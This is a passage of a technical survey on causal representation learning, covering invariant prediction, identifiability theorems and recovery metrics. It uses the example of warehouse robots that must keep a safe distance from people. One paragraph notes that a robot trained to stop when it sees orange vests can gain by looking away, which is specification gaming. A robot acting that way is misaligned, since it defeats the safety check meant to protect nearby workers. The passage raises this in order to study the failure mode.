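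$$\Pr(z \mid x) \propto \Pr(x \mid z)\,\Pr(z).$$

If only the mechanism that produces observations changes, $\Pr(x \mid z)$ changes. This case best supports the claim that the rule should stay the same, since nothing about people or collisions is different. It is also the case most likely to break the encoder, because the encoder learned to reverse the old mechanism.

### Environments that differ only in appearance

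*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) studies a setting where, by definition, only appearance changes. A *block Markov decision process* has hidden states, and each observation can come from only one of them, so the observations divide into separate blocks. The environments in a family share the same states, transition probabilities and rewards, and differ only in the function that turns states into observations, as when someone moves a robot's sensors or changes the lighting in a room.

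In this setting, there is always an ideal encoder that maps each observation, from any environment in the family, back to the state that produced it. A constraint that depends only on the state would keep its meaning exactly if it were written over this encoder's output.

The setting also requires that if two environments can produce the same observation, it comes from the same state in both. The mirrored camera from earlier violates this condition, so no function of a single image can be correct both before and after the mirroring. The blue vests satisfy it if the camera can tell the colours apart, but satisfying the condition guarantees only that a suitable encoder exists. Zhang and colleagues note that learning the encoder can be arbitrarily difficult if the environments share no observations. They concentrate on cases with helpful overlap, such as observations that consist of the true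 state plus irrelevant noise.

The search for the relevant variables builds on *invariant causal prediction*, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016. This method takes data from several environments and tests sets of variables as predictors of an outcome. It keeps each set for which one fixed formula works equally well in every environment, then selects the variables common to all the sets it kept.

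Suppose the company has one depot with orange vests and another with blue, and wants to predict near-collisions. A formula based on vest colour alone changes between the depots, so that set of variables fails. Distance alone passes, and so do distance and colour together, with a weight of zero on colour. Distance is the only variable in every set that passes. If both depots used orange vests, colour might have passed too, so the number of environments matters less than whether the right things vary between them.

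An agent also needs to predict what will happen next, so Zhang and colleagues apply the method repeatedly, finding the variables that determine the reward, then the variables that influence those, and so on. They prove that, under their assumptions, this full set of variables, called the reward's ancestors, is enough for planning in every environment in the family. For a cart balancing a pole, position and angle determine the current reward, but predicting future reward also requires both velocities. The same reasoning applies to a safety cost because it is also a function of the state. For example, if the safety cost depends on whether the agent is within 1.5 metres of a person, its ancestors include the person's walking speed.

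The choice of outcome therefore matters. In one of the paper's examples, a dishwashing robot can ignore the kitchen wallpaper because it doesn't affect the dishes. If a person in the kitchen doesn't affect the dishes either, a representation built only from reward can leave that person out. A constraint about people needs a representation built from the constraint's own cost.

Zhang and colleagues also bound how badly a learned model of the dynamics can do in a new environment:

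$$\text{error in the new environment} \;\le\; \delta + 2L\,W_1 .$$

Here $\delta$ is the model's average error in the old environment, and $L$ limits how sharply the next latent state can change when the current one changes. $W_1$ is the average distance the old latent states would have to move to match the distribution of new ones. For example, with $\delta = 0.05$ metres, $L=1$ and $W_1 = 0.1$ metres, the predicted position is off by at most 0.25 metres on average. A Christmas rush increases $W_1$, and the bound grows in proportion to that increase. But the result assumes an encoder that works in both environments. The paper concedes that its requirements are hard to guarantee in practice.

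### Changes that reach the harm itself

Other changes leave the encoder accurate but still make the rule fail. In the earlier braking example, the robot needs 1 metre to stop from 2 m/s, and the monitor lets it delay braking until the gap is about 2.7 metres. If water on the floor halves the braking rate, stopping takes 2 metres, and the robot ends up about 0.7 metres from the person even if its distance estimate is perfect. Only one mechanism has changed, as the sparse mechanism hypothesis predicts, but the constraint relied on it.

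The rule can also stop serving its purpose even when its meaning stays the same. If the company fits the robot with an arm that reaches two metres, keeping its body 1.5 metres from people no longer protects them.

The change may even involve a variable that did not exist during training. Yang and colleagues distinguish this case from ordinary distribution shift. Their system, CSR, is a world model with a small set of numbers, $\theta$, that describe what is particular to the current environment. In a new environment, CSR first adjusts only $\theta$. If the model then predicts observations about as well as it did on the original task, the old variables are enough. If not, CSR adds new latent variables and learns how they connect to the old ones. Finally, it removes variables that are unnecessary for the current task.

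The method was tested on a series of four versions of the cart-and-pole task, where the maximum score is 500. DreamerV3 has no explicit causal structure. AdaRL separates shared factors from environment-specific ones but can't add variables.

| Version of the task | DreamerV3 | AdaRL | CSR | Steps CSR needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Different cart mass and gravity | 398 | 468 | 500 | 2,000 |
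| Friction between cart and track | 312 | 410 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Additional possible forces | 356 | 408 | 500 | 10,000 |

These results support the idea that causal structure helps an agent adapt, since CSR needed far fewer steps for each new version than for the original. But the scores measure balancing, not safety, and a constraint has to hold during those 4,000 steps as well as after them. Also, no one wrote a rule about friction before the model had a variable for it. When CSR adds a variable, a person still has to work out what it represents and whether any rule should mention it.

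The prediction check may be the most useful part for safety, because it could warn an operator that the old variables no longer suffice. It might even detect the mirrored camera, since the image would move the wrong way when the robot turned. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) similarly shows that, under certain assumptions about the causal structure, the pattern of prediction errors in the old data reveals something about how an unmeasured cause affects the outcome.

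### Do causal predictors hold up better in practice?

Researchers can test the underlying idea without an encoder by using tabular data, whose columns already have names. If causal relationships are the stable ones, a model that predicts an outcome from its causes should transfer better to a new population than a model that uses every column.

Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), using 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset had natural divisions. For example, the income models were tested on New England after training on other parts of the United States, and the unemployment models were tested on people without a high school diploma.

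Using published research and advice from a medical practitioner, they sorted the columns by their relation to the outcome. For diabetes, they counted four of the 25 columns as clearly causal, including education and former smoking. A broader group of 17 "arguably causal" columns also included obesity, which can be both a cause and a consequence of diabetes. Six columns, including high blood pressure, were effects of diabetes.

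The main comparison involved about 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, the best models used every column, both on familiar populations and on new ones, allowing for error bars. Models using the broader causal group also beat those using the narrow one in every task. In seven tasks, the models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the most common answer.

In seven tasks, models that used all columns lost significantly less accuracy on new populations than models that used only the clear causes. The clear-cause models had an advantage only for hospital mortality, where they simply predicted the majority outcome, which can give stable accuracy without being useful. Adding *effects* of the outcome to the causal columns improved accuracy on new populations in all five tasks where such columns existed. Special-purpose causal methods never beat ordinary models that used the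 broader causal group.

Nastl and Hardt stress that this doesn't contradict the theory, which promises something narrower. If the model includes all of an outcome's direct causes, and the mechanism that produces the outcome stays fixed, then the causal coefficients solve

$$\theta_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\text{loss}(\theta)\big],$$

where $Q$ ranges over arbitrarily large interventions on the other variables. In other words, the causal model has the best worst case. It can easily lose in a mild case, and its guarantee disappears if a cause is missing from the data. Their conclusion is that real tables rarely meet these conditions, so advocates of causal methods should produce real benchmarks where the methods win.

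Two replies explain the results differently. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked at three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many columns labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in predicting income, were among those whose relationship with the outcome changed most between populations, while for many other columns it barely changed. The researchers conclude that either the labels were wrong or unmeasured factors were interfering.

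They then simulated data where the answer is known:

$$y = a x + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal variable and $\mathbf{r}$ the others. They trained with $s=1$. When $s$ stayed at 1, the model with all variables won, and when it flipped to $-1$, the causal model won. The sizes are easy to work out in the simplest version, with a single non-causal variable, $b=1$ and everything at unit variance. The expected squared error is 1 for the full model and 2 for the causal one without the flip. With the flip it is 5 for the full model and still 2 for the causal one.

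In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen and colleagues (2024) reach a compatible conclusion about benchmarks in general. A dataset can show the benefit of causal representations only if misleading correlations reverse, or become weak enough, in the new environment.

In the experiments with boosted decision trees in *When Shifts Happen*, accuracy on new populations was 69.9% with causal columns, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all columns. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues attribute the gap to hidden confounders, which are unmeasured variables that influence both the inputs and the outcome and differ between populations. For example, local economic conditions might affect both schooling and income. A column that causes neither schooling nor income can still improve predictions because it carries information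 about those conditions.

Both replies are persuasive about why the causal models did worse, but they are less reassuring for anyone who wants to build on causal variables. Nastl and Hardt had named columns and decades of social science to guide them, and if the critics are right, they still often picked unstable columns. An engineer looking at an unlabelled latent vector has much less information.

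### An effect can be more reliable than a cause

Causes aren't the only variables with stable relationships to an outcome. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give an artificial example with two training environments and one new one. These are the error rates of three predictors:

| What the predictor uses | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | New environment |
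|---|---|---|---|
| The causes, plus an unstable correlate | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A stable effect of the outcome | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The first predictor appears nearly perfect in the original environment but does no better than chance in the new one. The causal predictor is stable across environments, as the theory predicts, but its performance is mediocre in both. The best predictor in the new environment uses an effect of the outcome rather than any of its causes, and it works because the mechanism that produces that effect stayed the same.

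This case is the closest to what an encoder does. A camera image is an effect of where people stand, so an encoder always infers causes from effects. The advice to use only causes is useless here, because the image contains no causes of a person's position. The engineers need an effect whose mechanism won't change. The vest order changes how the number of orange pixels depends on distance, but not how a person's height in the image does. A laser rangefinder, which times how long light takes to return, may be better still.

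### What a few new measurements can buy

So far, the engineers have had to choose an encoder without data from the new environment. In practice, they could take a few measurements with a tape measure on the first morning the blue vests are in use. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ask in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* when causal knowledge makes such a small sample more useful.

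They consider linear models. Causal knowledge supplies a list of candidate predictors, each trained on plentiful old data with a different set of variables, and a few labelled examples from the new environment help choose among them. The margin $\Delta$ is the difference in error between the best candidate and a worse one in the new environment. Roughly $1/\Delta$ new examples are enough to exploit the better candidate, subject to a minimum that grows with the number of variables. They also prove that no method can reliably exploit it with many fewer than $1/\Delta$.

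Their worked example has an outcome with two causes and two effects. The noise in every variable has a standard deviation of 1. In the new environment, both causes and one of the effects shift by an amount $t$, while the other effect keeps its mechanism. The expected squared errors are:

- 1 for a model that uses only the causes, whatever the value of $t$;
- $\tfrac12$ for a model that adds the stable effect, again whatever the value of $t$;
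- $\tfrac13 + \tfrac{t^2}{9}$ for a model that uses everything.

At $t=1$, the model with all the variables has the lowest error, 0.44. It does worse than the model with the stable effect once $t$ exceeds $\sqrt{3/2}\approx 1.22$, and worse than the causes-only model once $t$ exceeds $\sqrt6 \approx 2.45$. At $t=3$, the error of the model with all the variables is 1.33. This fits Nastl and Hardt's findings well, since most of their populations may not have differed enough for causal knowledge to help.

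Large shifts also make the choice easier, because the margin grows with $t^2$. In simulations, four new examples were enough for small and large shifts but not for medium ones, where bad candidates are harder to spot. Eight examples did much better. Kostin and colleagues also ran their procedure on a physical test rig with a light source, polarisers and sensors. After a strong intervention, the model trained on all the old data had the largest error, and their procedure needed few new measurements to reach a low error.

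For the warehouse, this suggests keeping several encoders, such as one that relies on colour and one that relies on body height, and taking some measurements as soon as anything changes. The guarantees assume linear models and a stable mechanism for the outcome, so they don't cover deep networks that read images. They also concern average error, which can be the same for two encoders even if one makes all its mistakes on people who are close.

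### From predictions to constraints

The difference between average and worst-case error affects how much the tabular evidence should count against causal variables. Nastl and Hardt measured overall accuracy, which is the right score for many predictions. But a constraint should be judged by how it performs in bad conditions, where causal methods are supposed to help, and there is some evidence that they do. The method in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), which tries to separate causal from environment-specific information, was competitive with the baselines on average and beat all of them in its worst environment.

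Agents also create shifts of their own, unlike the people in a census table, who don't change their behavior to fool an income predictor. A robot that has to stop whenever it sees orange can gain by looking away, as in the earlier case of the bare wall. Its own training can then produce the kind of reversal that the tabular datasets mostly lacked. The case for causal variables is therefore stronger for constraints than for ordinary prediction. Encoder errors also matter more, because the robot gains just as much from situations where $\hat d$ is too large.

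In the tabular studies, the variables were already given as columns such as "education" and "age", and the only question was which ones to use. A robot's encoder has to construct its variables from pixels, a difficulty those studies leave out, and it may produce mixtures such as the earlier $d+h$ and $d-h$. Neither mixture isolates distance, so the data or the training method has to separate $d$ from $h$ before anyone chooses among the variables.

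## When data can determine the causal variables

More images can force an encoder to replace $d+h$ and $d-h$ with separate variables for distance and vest colour only if those variables are *identifiable*.

A model here consists of an observation function $g$ and a distribution over the latent variables $z$. Two models are *observationally equivalent* if they produce the same distribution of observations in every environment the data come from. The latent variables are identifiable up to a stated ambiguity if they differ by at most that ambiguity between any two observationally equivalent models that satisfy the assumptions.

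The size of the ambiguity decides what a rule can refer to. The encoder turns the true variables into $\hat z = E(g(z))$. In *elementwise recovery*, some reordering $\pi$ and some invertible function $\phi_i$ for each variable satisfy

$$\hat z_{\pi(i)} = \phi_i(z_i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

In *block recovery* of a set of variables $I$, an equally large set $\hat I$ of learned coordinates satisfies

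$$\hat z_{\hat I} = \phi_I(z_I)$$

for some invertible $\phi_I$. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, define both in this way. An encoder that outputs the logarithm of the distance and a reversed colour scale has recovered both variables elementwise. The pair $d+h$ and $d-h$ recovers only the block $\{d,h\}$.

For a general $g$, interventions alone can't do better than elementwise recovery. A model could represent distance in feet, or in logarithms of metres, and adjust $g$ to produce exactly the same images. Unlabelled data therefore can't determine which value of the learned variable corresponds to 1.5 metres.

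### A rotation that no amount of data reveals

Let $z_1$ measure how close the nearest person is and $z_2$ how orange their vest is. Rescale both and suppose that they are independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rule forbids $z_1 > 2$. Now rotate the two axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

The joint density of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is proportional to $e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation preserves that distance, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard normals. A different model can draw $u_1$ and $u_2$, undo the rotation and then apply $g$. It produces the same images with the same frequencies as the true model, so the engineers can't tell which one they have learned.

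Suppose they have the rival and write the rule as $u_1 > 2$. Each rule stops the robot 2.3% of the time, since a standard normal variable exceeds 2 with probability 0.0228. Both stop it together when $z_1 > 2$ and $z_2 > 2\sqrt2 - z_1$:

$$\Pr(z_1>2,\ u_1>2) = \int_2^\infty \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\big[1-\Phi(2\sqrt2 - t)\big]\,dt \approx 0.0075,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. The share of true violations that the rotated rule catches is $0.0075/0.0228$, or about a third. In 100,000 images, it misses about 1,520 of the 2,275 violations and makes about 1,520 needless stops, so the total number of stops looks right.

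The rotated rule catches even fewer violations if the new vest order moves the average of $z_2$ two standard deviations towards blue. True violations are as common as before, but replacing $2\sqrt2$ with $2\sqrt2 + 2$ in the same integral shows that the rule now catches about 1% of them. A rule over $z_1$ would still catch them all.

The example is an instance of a theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018). Any set of two or more independent latent variables with a density, normal or not, has infinitely many alternatives with the same distribution in which every new variable depends on every old one. The proof converts each variable to its percentile and then to a standard normal, applies a rotation or another orthogonal map that mixes all of them, and converts back.

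Whether data can determine the causal variables depends partly on how flexible $g$ is. If the observations were a linear function of two independent uniform variables, a rotation would visibly turn a square cloud of points into a diamond. A non-linear $g$ can bend the diamond back into a square, hiding the rotation. This is why statisticians have long been able to separate independent non-normal signals that mix linearly, while the general non-linear problem has no such solution.

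The theorem covers independent variables, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also concerns arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that happens to favour the right solution. Engineers can't confirm this from unlabelled images, so it is a poor basis for a safety rule. They need additional information to identify the right solution.

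### Changing one variable at a time

Suppose the engineers collect a second set of images in which only the mechanism behind $z_1$ has changed, raising its variance from 1 to 4. In the rotated coordinates, the variances of both $u_1$ and $u_2$ rise from 1 to 2.5, and their covariance goes from 0 to −1.5. Under the rotated model, two mechanisms must have changed, so the engineers can reject it if they know that only one did. The idea of sparse mechanism shifts, which earlier supported an argument about which rules last, is here a premise in a proof.

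*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where both $g$ and the latent causal model are linear. It shows that one intervention on each latent variable is enough to determine the latent variables, but if any variable lacks an intervention, different models can produce the same data. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the sufficiency result to systems with more latent variables than observed ones, where the method needs non-normal features of the data as well as covariances.

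The kind of intervention matters as well as the number of interventions. Suppose the number of people in an aisle, $c$, affects the distance $d$ to the nearest one, and consider the false variable $d' = d + kc$ for some constant $k$. If the company asks people to step back from robots, the intervention is soft, because distance still depends on crowding. It changes only the mechanism of $d$, or only that of $d'$ if the model uses $d'$ instead, so $d'$ explains the data as well as $d$.

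For a hard intervention, the engineers could have a volunteer stand at distances drawn from a list, regardless of how crowded the aisle is. Then $d$ is independent of $c$ but $d'$ is not, which shows that $d'$ is the false variable. With only soft interventions, each variable can remain mixed with its *ancestors*, meaning its causes, their causes and so on. Crowding is not mixed with any other variable in this example because it has no causes in the model.

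*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) compares these results with its own theorems and with two sets of theorems from 2023, one by Buchholz and colleagues and the other by von Kügelgen and colleagues. In the table, "general" means without a fixed formula, though $g$ must always be smooth and invertible.

| Theorem | Observation function $g$ | Latent causal model | Interventions per variable | What the data determine |
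|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear Gaussian | One hard | Each variable, up to scale |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear Gaussian | One soft | Each variable, mixed with its ancestors |
| Buchholz and others | General | Linear Gaussian | One hard | Each variable, up to scale |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | General | One hard | Each variable, up to scale |
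| von Kügelgen and others | General | General | Two hard, in known pairs | Each variable, elementwise |
| Varici and colleagues | General | General | Two hard, pairs unknown, plus undisturbed data | Each variable, elementwise |

A warehouse camera belongs in the last two rows, since neither images nor people's movements follow linear formulas. Those rows also require the most demanding experiments. Someone would have to set every latent variable, including the lighting and shelf positions, in two different ways.

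### Why two hard interventions are enough

The proof by Varici and colleagues uses the *score* of a distribution, which is the gradient of its log-density, $s(z) = \nabla_z \log p(z)$. In a causal model, the log-density is a sum with one term per variable:

$$\log p(z) = \sum_i \log p_i(z_i \mid \text{causes of } z_i).$$

Take two environments with different hard interventions on the same variable $z_i$, so that it has density $q_i$ in one and $\tilde q_i$ in the other. All the other terms are the same in both environments. They cancel when we subtract the scores:

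$$\Delta = s(z)-\tilde s(z) = \Big(0,\dots,0,\ \frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\log\frac{q_i(z_i)}{\tilde q_i(z_i)},\ 0,\dots,0\Big).$$

In the true variables, then, the difference has only one non-zero entry. Comparing one intervention with undisturbed data would also give non-zero entries for the causes of $z_i$.

Now express the same difference in an encoder's coordinates. Let $J$ be the matrix of partial derivatives of $\hat z$ with respect to $z$. Changing coordinates adds a term to each log-density, but it is the same term in both environments and cancels as well. What remains is

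$$\hat\Delta = J^{-\top}\Delta .$$

If the encoder mixes variables, $J^{-\top}$ spreads the difference's one non-zero entry over several coordinates. The method therefore searches for an encoder that allows perfect reconstruction of the image and gives every such difference a single non-zero entry. Each column of $J^{-\top}$ then has one non-zero entry, and no two of these entries can share a row because $J$ is invertible. So each learned coordinate depends on exactly one true variable.

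The 45-degree rotation illustrates this. Suppose $z_1$ has mean 1 under one intervention and mean 0 under the other, with variance 1 under both. The score difference is $(1, 0)$ in the true coordinates and about $(0.71, -0.71)$ in the rotated ones. The rotated encoder gives a score difference with two non-zero entries where one is possible, so the search rejects it.

For this to work, the two interventions on each variable must differ enough that the entry is non-zero almost everywhere. Any two different normal distributions with the same variance satisfy this, as do most other pairs. The method also needs the scores, which in practice engineers have to estimate from a limited number of images.

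### Paired views, actions and labels

Controlled experiments on every variable are rarely practical, but other kinds of data can also break the tie.

One is a pair of observations that share some latent variables, such as a photograph and a copy with the vests recoloured. The engineers train the encoder to give both images the same output while keeping as much information as possible. In the rotation example, suppose the images share $z_1$ but differ in $z_2$. Any output that depends on $u_1$ alone would change with $z_2$, so only functions of $z_1$ stay the same for both images. When several variables are shared, the method recovers them as a block. Acartürk and colleagues credit this result to a 2021 paper by von Kügelgen and others, which allows the shared variables to influence the ones that vary.

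The guarantee holds only if the alteration leaves the shared variables unchanged and varies everything else enough. If the engineers recolour the vests but never change the lighting, the lighting stays in the same block as people's positions.

A robot can also create useful variation through its own actions. Driving forward changes its distance from a packer but not the colour of the packer's vest. Phillip Lippe and co-authors developed this approach for video in 2022 and 2023. According to Varici and colleagues, the early version assumes that variables influence one another only from one time step to the next, while the later ones allow effects within a step if the data are diverse enough. The early version also requires information about which variables each action affects. BISCUIT, from 2023, drops that requirement and instead assumes that each variable has two mechanisms, one for when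 the action affects it and one for when it does not. With this assumption and further conditions, including that different variables respond to different patterns of action, BISCUIT achieves elementwise recovery.

Data still cannot separate two variables that always respond together, such as a robot's distance to a packer and its distance to the shelf she is leaning on. A robot that learns about distance through its own actions also has to try short distances, which it should do with a mannequin or in a simulator rather than near a person.

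Labels are the most direct remedy. If the engineers measure $d$ for each training image and minimise the average of $(E(x)-d)^2$, the best possible encoder returns the average distance among situations that look like $x$. When the image determines the distance, that average is $d$ itself. This removes the rotation ambiguity, because even the best predictor using only $u_1$ would leave half the variance of $z_1$ unexplained. Measured labels also determine which number represents distance, whether it rises or falls with distance, and what its units are. Engineers can do this for one variable without recovering the others.

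Labels can help determine the causal variables even if they don't measure them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) group class labels, environment names and time as auxiliary information in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*. A model can use this information to give the latent variables a different distribution for each label. Elementwise recovery is then possible under extra assumptions, typically that the variables are independent given the label and that their distributions vary enough between labels.

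I expect most engineers to choose measured labels for a rule about distance, and the theory supports that choice. Theorems about unlabelled data matter more when nobody can measure the relevant quantity, or when measuring it in every new warehouse costs too much.

### When an intervention changes several variables

Real changes usually affect several variables at once. A volunteer who walks down an aisle changes both coordinates of her position and the direction she is facing. In October 2026, Acartürk and colleagues proved that it is still possible to identify the affected variables as a group from such changes.

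Let $I$ be the set of all variables that at least one environment changes, and let $m$ be their number. For each of $K$ changed environments, subtract the undisturbed score from the new one, and put the results side by side as the columns of a matrix $D(z)$. The theorem replaces separate interventions on each variable with two conditions:

- Every cause of a variable in $I$ is also in $I$, so the rows of $D$ outside $I$ are zero.
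- At almost every $z$, the columns of $D$ span all $m$ directions of the block, which takes at least $m$ changed environments.

The proof reuses the formula for score differences. In the encoder's coordinates, the matrix becomes $\hat D = J^{-\top}D$. Suppose the encoder allows perfect reconstruction and confines the non-zero rows of $\hat D$ to $m$ coordinates, $\hat I$. For the remaining coordinates, $\hat I^c$, this means that

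$$\big[J^{-\top}\big]_{\hat I^c,\,I}\; D_I = 0 .$$

The columns of $D_I$ span every direction in the block, so the matrix multiplying $D_I$ on the left must be zero. Inverting $J^{-1}$ block by block then gives $\partial \hat z_j/\partial z_k = 0$ for every $j$ in $\hat I$ and every $k$ outside $I$. The learned block therefore depends only on variables in the true block, and the same zero entries make the relation between the two blocks invertible.

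In the warehouse, volunteers could walk in enough different patterns to put position and heading in the block while leaving vest colour out. But the condition on causes is easy to violate. If the time of day influences where people stand, it has to be in the block too, so some environment has to change the distribution of times of day.

The protection also works in only one direction, because the learned coordinates outside the block may still depend on variables inside it. A rule about vest colour that uses those outside coordinates could therefore be affected when someone moves. The theorem still assumes independent samples, a known number of latent variables and an image that determines all of them. The last assumption fails whenever a shelf hides a person. Acartürk and colleagues needed more than one camera in their robot-arm simulations when a joint was consistently out of sight.

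*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to individual variables by using many more environments. The interventions may be soft, change several variables at once and have unknown targets. The latent model must have additive Gaussian noise or a generalisation of it, and its mechanisms can't be linear in every environment. Under these assumptions, the data determine the whole causal graph. Each learned variable is a function of one true variable and possibly its *surrounding parents*, which are direct causes of that variable and of all its direct effects.

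For example, if $z_1$ and $z_3$ both cause $z_2$, the method recovers $z_1$ and $z_3$ separately, but the learned version of $z_2$ may be a mixture of all three. By the paper's formula, even this small system needs at least 18 environments, and a chain of three variables needs at least 14. The April 2026 revision uses a simpler definition of the remaining mixture and withdraws an earlier claim to improve on a competing result.

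### Few environments and finite data

Changing several variables at once can also reduce the number of environments needed. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability* that about $\log n_z$ environments are enough for $n_z$ latent variables when both $g$ and the causal model are linear. Their result doesn't require knowing which variables each environment changes.

The interventions silence variables by removing all their variation. With six variables and four environments, the engineers could silence each variable in a different pair of environments. Each variable would then be the only one active in both of the remaining environments, so its contribution to the observations would be the one direction of variation they share. The same method would need only ten environments for 252 variables, whereas intervening on one variable at a time would take 252 environments. The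 full result also needs undisturbed data and a change in the relative noise levels, which reveals the causal graph.

Lee and colleagues also bound the error with a finite number of samples $N$. If the observations have $p$ dimensions and at most $r$ variables stay active in any environment, the typical error in each column of the estimated matrix that maps latent variables to observations is at most of order

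$$\sqrt{\frac{r\,\log(pN)}{N}} .$$

Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes four times as much data. An earlier bound for single-variable interventions shrank with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it took sixteen times as much data. The formula omits constants, so engineers can't use it to calculate how many images they need. It also assumes linearity, which does not hold for real cameras.

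It also assumes observations without noise. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) allows for noise and estimates a distribution over the latent variables behind each observation. It assumes a linear $g$, a known causal graph and known intervention targets. A distribution is more useful for constraints than a single estimate. Given only an estimate of 1.7 metres, the robot would proceed, but if there is a 20% chance that the true distance is below 1.5 metres, it should stop.

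### Which rules the engineers can still write

Elementwise recovery works well for a limit on one variable. A continuous invertible function of a single number either always rises or always falls, so $d<1.5$ becomes a threshold on one learned coordinate. Once the engineers know which coordinate represents distance, they can place a person at 1.5 metres to find the threshold and at 3 metres to find the direction. The earlier braking condition needs more calibration because it combines the gap with the square of the speed. The engineers would have to measure the whole curve $\phi_i$ for both variables. If each variable is recovered up to scale, one measurement at a known non-zero value is enough to determine its scale.

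With block recovery, the engineers can express any rule that depends only on variables in the block. If $A$ is the set of forbidden values, then

$$z_I \in A \iff \hat z_{\hat I} \in \phi_I(A).$$

Suppose the block consists of a person's two floor coordinates relative to the robot. The forbidden circle of radius 1.5 metres becomes a distorted region in the learned coordinates. Engineers can't write down the region's edge by hand, but they can train a classifier to learn it from labelled examples. They don't need to recover the two coordinates separately for this constraint, but they would if they wanted to hold one fixed while the other changed, as a path-specific objective might require.

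The other variables in the block matter more. If the block mixes distance with vest colour, a correct region still exists, but the engineers need labelled examples with vests of every colour to find it. If all their examples have orange vests, they have to guess where the region's edge lies for blue ones. If the block excludes colour, any region drawn in it treats orange and blue vests at the same position alike. A block of position variables without colour is therefore nearly as good as elementwise recovery for a rule that must still work when the vests change.

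Mixing with ancestors causes a subtler problem. Suppose the learned variable is $d' = d + 0.1c$, where $c$ is the number of people in the aisle. The engineers calibrate the rule with five people present and stop the robot when $d' < 2$, which corresponds to a distance of 1.5 metres. During the Christmas rush there are ten people, and the same threshold doesn't stop the robot until it is 1 metre away. The engineers can correct this by writing the rule over both $d'$ and $c$, if they know to look for the mixture.

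### Images that the training environments could not produce

All these guarantees cover only the images that the training environments can produce, which form the *support* of $P$, because observational equivalence compares distributions only on those images. Two encoders can both be correct on the support while one of them returns "10 metres" for every other image. Both satisfy every condition in the proofs, so no theorem of this kind can establish which is correct on an image outside the support.

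Whether the vest order takes the robot outside the support depends on the old data. Most of the general theorems assume that every combination of latent values has some chance of occurring, which includes a blue vest at one metre if vest colour is a latent variable. In that case, the new order only makes such images more common. An exact encoder inverts $g$, so the change in frequency doesn't affect it.

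With finite data, that assurance is weak. Of the 10,000 images in the earlier example, 1,000 had someone nearby, and only 50 of those people wore a vest that wasn't orange. If none of the 50 vests was blue, the engineers have no evidence about blue vests at close range. A linear $g$ would solve this, since a matrix learned from some values applies to all others, but $g$ is not linear for a camera.

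Changes to the observation function $g$ are harder still, because every theorem here that combines several environments assumes that they share the same $g$. A new lens, fog or a mirrored camera breaks that assumption. For the guarantee to cover such a change, the engineers have to treat the fog or the lens as another latent variable, vary it in the training data, and make sure that people's positions can still be recovered from the image.

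## How well existing methods recover causal variables

The theorems assume an encoder that fits unlimited data perfectly. A real encoder learns from a limited set of images, and its training may end in a poor solution. Researchers measure how well it recovers the causal variables on data where they know the true values, either from a simulation or from an experiment whose inputs they set.

### How researchers score recovery

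The most common score is the *mean correlation coefficient*, or MCC. Researchers compute the correlation between every true variable and every learned coordinate. They then pair each of the $n$ variables with a different coordinate, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that gives the highest average:

$$\text{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\operatorname{corr}(z_i,\hat z_{\pi(i)})\big| .$$

An encoder that recovers every variable up to scale scores 1. A second score, $R^2$, is the share of a true variable's variance that a regression can predict from the learned coordinates. $R^2$ suits block recovery because the regression can undo mixing within the block. For methods that also estimate the causal graph, the *structural Hamming distance* counts the arrows that differ from the true graph, and a reversed arrow counts twice.

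MCC and $R^2$ give little indication of the problem with the 45-degree rotation from earlier. Each rotated coordinate has a correlation of about 0.71 with each true variable, so the MCC is also about 0.71, while $R^2$ is a perfect 1. Yet a rule written over one of those coordinates detected only a third of the true violations.

An average is also a poor guide to how well a method recovers any particular variable. An MCC of 0.83 over six variables could mean that each scores 0.83, or that the method recovers five almost perfectly and barely recovers the sixth, which might be the distance to a person.

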